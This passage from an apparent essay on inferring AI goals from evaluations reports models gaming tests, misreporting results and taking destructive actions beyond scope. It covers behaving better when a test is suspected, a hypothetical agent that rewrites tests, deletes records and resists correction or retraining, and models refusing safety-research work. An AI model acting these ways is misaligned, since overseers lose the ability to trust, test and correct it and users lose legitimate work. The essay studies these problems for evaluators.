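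Everyone knew the model's goal, but the model had the same goal in the other 34 runs, where it stayed within the scope. No one could have predicted from the goal alone which runs would go wrong. The model's earlier conduct was a better guide. Anthropic had already reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activations indicated it was aware of breaking the rules as it did so.

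In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

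This could be a false belief, too little concern for the people, or a convenient excuse. The model's answers to direct questions are evidence against an honest mistake, but they don't rule one out, because a model can give one answer when questioned and assume something else in the middle of a task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right for prediction, since a system that readily convinces itself that its victims are imaginary is dangerous whatever its goal. But to correct the problem, developers need to know which explanation is true.

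### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that we can usually guess what an animal wants. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, so a biologist can infer something about an animal's beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the desires and the beliefs, and can observe only the action. The paper compares the obvious candidate for a model's goal, "reduce the training loss", to saying that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness, which animals don't seem to think about.

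Their experiments show how hard it can be to identify even a model's beliefs. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty test, the model plays an agent guarding a secret facility. After a security breach, the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its ramrod-straight posture and the adrenaline in its veins. The reply reads like fiction, though an evaluator could label it a lie. Across such scenarios, telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

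Gemini behaved differently when its instructions simply stated that it was Qwen, a model from another company. The researchers found it very hard to talk Gemini out of claiming to be Qwen, and they think the instructions had changed what it believed about itself. If so, the claim wasn't a lie.

An evaluation can conclude even less when the goal itself is uncertain. In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question, tells the model that a correct answer would help him build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like an attempt to trick him, but then defeated that purpose by explaining that it was deliberately disrupting his plan. The researchers think it may have wanted both to refuse and to follow the format instruction. They also allow that it may have wanted to deceive him but couldn't suppress its usual disclaimer.

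Actions can provide better evidence than conversation. When a chatbot contradicts itself, it is often unclear which statement reflects its belief, but if an agent reports running a check that it never ran, its actions show that the report is false. However, an agent's behavior on real tasks has more possible explanations, so an evaluator may find it no easier to say why the agent acted as it did.

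### When the system suspects a test

A goal attribution can also be wrong because the system behaved differently for the evaluators. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with bad goals may behave well when doing so helps it. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, points out that to do this systematically, a system must be able to deceive people and recognise when it is being tested.

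Leading models now routinely recognise tests. In one pre-release test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure and a more explicit example, in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

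A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic tried to measure how much this awareness affects what its models do. An investigator used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activations in each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored how far awareness of the test had shaped the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's November system card. The judge connected the awareness to a concrete choice or action in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

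cheema objects that the system card gives little idea of how the awareness changed those choices, or by how much. This matters a great deal for what an evaluator may conclude. Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 runs and misbehaves in 10. That is a rate of 1 per cent overall. But if all 10 cases come from the 40 runs in which it suspected nothing, the rate in those runs is 25 per cent, and those are the runs that most resemble real use. Even a spotless record means less than it seems to. With 1,000 clean runs, we could normally be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 0.3 per cent. With only 40, we could put it no lower than about 7 per cent.

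Separating the runs in this way requires knowing when the model was suspicious. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 didn't always mention its suspicions. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal activations, partly so they can use steering, which means changing those activations directly and watching what the model does.

A simpler method is to tell a model that it is in a test and see whether its behaviour changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a honeypot, a task that offers an obvious but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57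 to 53 per cent. (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse.)

These results came from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative, but they fit what happened on other tasks. On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent. But Fable 5.2 also misreported numbers in its own solutions, and it cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have a flawed grader. An evaluator who had seen only its honeypot results would have thought it much more honest than it was.

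Test awareness also makes it harder to tell whether a model has improved. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when investigators studied the hacking incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or just knew they were being tested. Only better training would give us reason to expect the improvement to continue in real use.

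### "This agent aims to maximise its test score"

Suppose evaluators watch an AI agent repair software. Each job comes with automated tests, and the agent's score is the share that pass. When it can't find a bug, it sometimes rewrites the tests so that the faulty program passes. The evaluators rule out clumsiness and conclude that the agent aims to maximise its test score. The table lists five things someone might infer from this finding, each of which requires further premises.

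| Conclusion | Further premises | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Result sought: it will get as many tests to pass as it can | It knows which tests count, is able to make them pass and has no competing goal that matters more | Measure its repair skills separately, then change which tests count |
| Means used: it will rewrite tests instead of repairing the program | It can rewrite them, expects a higher score from doing so and doesn't object strongly enough to refrain | Vary the difficulty of the repair and the chance that a reviewer will notice |
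| Side effects: it will delete customer records that slow the tests down | Deleting them raises the score, and it doesn't care enough about the records or the customers | Offer a harmless way to speed up the tests, then make that way gradually less effective |
| Response to correction: it will carry on when a user tells it to stop | Stopping would cost it points that it cares about, it is able to continue and it has no stronger motive to obey | Ask it to stop when every test already passes, and again when some still fail |
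| Conduct in a new setting: it will cut corners on a job that has no tests | It treats something else there as its score, and its beliefs and way of choosing lead it to cut corners | Give it realistic jobs without tests, some with a customer rating and some with none |

The result is the easiest to predict, but even there "score" is ambiguous. The agent's goal might be for the tests to pass or for the grading program to print a high number. Both goals lead to the same behavior until the agent gets a chance to alter the grading program. An evaluator needs to determine which goal the agent has only if the agent might get that chance.

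An agent's choice of means depends on the alternatives and the risk of being caught, as it did for the system that could take extra computers. Suppose a repair succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and rewriting the tests always works unless a reviewer notices, in which case the score is zero. The agent will attempt the repair, and so look honest, until the chance of discovery falls below 20 per cent. Such shortcuts are common enough for evaluators to take seriously. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability tests.

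As with the robot and the flower bed, an agent that cared even slightly about the customer records would spare them if a harmless way to speed up the tests worked just as well. The evaluators could offer such a method and make it less and less effective until the agent starts deleting records, which would show roughly how many points the records are worth to it. If it deletes them even when the harmless method works just as well, either it doesn't care about them or it doesn't know about the other method.

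Whether the agent resists correction depends on which scores it wants and whether correction would lower them. If every test already passes, the agent loses no points by stopping, so stopping isn't evidence that it is obedient. If 10 of 100 tests still fail, it could give up as many as 10 points by stopping, so its response is more informative. If developers announce that they will retrain it tomorrow to care less about scores, an agent that wants high scores in all its future jobs has a reason to resist, but one that cares only about today's score does not. The finding was based on a few rewritten tests, which don't show which of these two goals the agent has.

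The agent's behaviour is hardest to predict in the new setting, because a job without tests has no test score to maximise. The agent might do nothing useful, write some easy tests of its own, or try to please the customer. Its choice depends on what it learned to treat as a score in training, and "maximises its test score" only describes the resulting behaviour in jobs with tests. Even the right description can fail to determine what the agent does when the environment changes, as the bounds on the medical AI showed.

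Several goals could explain the drop in cheating that peralice found. The added line told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured agent behaviour. A model trying to get a high score could infer that cheating would now lower it. A model trying to look good to observers would also cheat less, and so would one that took the line as a hint that its developers disapproved of shortcuts. The evaluators could try to separate the first explanation from the other two by telling the model that people will read its work but only the tests count towards its score. If the model believes this, it should go back to cheating if it is trying to get a high score, but not under the other two explanations.

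### Testing goals and testing behaviour

Evaluators could avoid many of these problems by not attributing goals at all. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests, for instance, measuring whether a model behaves differently when its prompt makes it more obvious that the model is being tested, which requires no theory of what the model wants. The researchers also point out that developers can measure flattery directly and train against it without deciding whether the model intends to deceive anyone.

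AISI used this approach to test whether models would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four leading models work as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. They varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the model faced replacement and how much freedom it had. They found no confirmed sabotage, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. According to Souly and colleagues, the test runs were realistic enough that none of the models could reliably tell them from real use.

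This result holds regardless of what the models wanted, but it covers only the situations that the researchers thought of. In later tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage research unprompted. AISI declined to conclude that models would never do so in real use, because it had tested a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models' awareness of being tested had affected the results. Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage that was already under way, a difference that tests of whether models start sabotage would have missed.

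Identifying a goal is useful mainly because it can suggest situations nobody has tested. Knowing the objective in the hidden-objectives audit would have led an evaluator directly to the five extra biases, and an evaluator who suspects that the coding agent wants high scores could give it a task that isn't scored. But such extrapolations can fail, as in the study where models' preferences between outcomes didn't affect how well they wrote. The evaluator therefore still has to run the new test after predicting its result.

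Knowing a system's goal would be most valuable if the system behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, because its behaviour in tests would then reveal almost nothing. Evaluators would have to look for the goal in the system's training and internal workings. This might work, as it did for three of the four audit teams, but a system's behaviour can follow a pattern that no single part of its internal workings represents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may contain no representation of them, because it finds each one by searching ahead. A model's behaviour could therefore be directed at a goal even if evaluators can't find that goal in its activations.

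An assessment of a system's goals can be one part of a wider argument about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on an alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, and an analysis of how the models were trained. The report makes separate claims about what the models could do without anyone noticing and whether other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

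This is a sensible way to use a goal attribution, because the safeguards may still work if the attribution is wrong. A company could let the coding agent run the tests but not rewrite them, and keep a backup of the customer records where the agent can't reach it. Neither precaution depends on knowing whether the agent wants a high score, a satisfied customer or something nobody has thought of.
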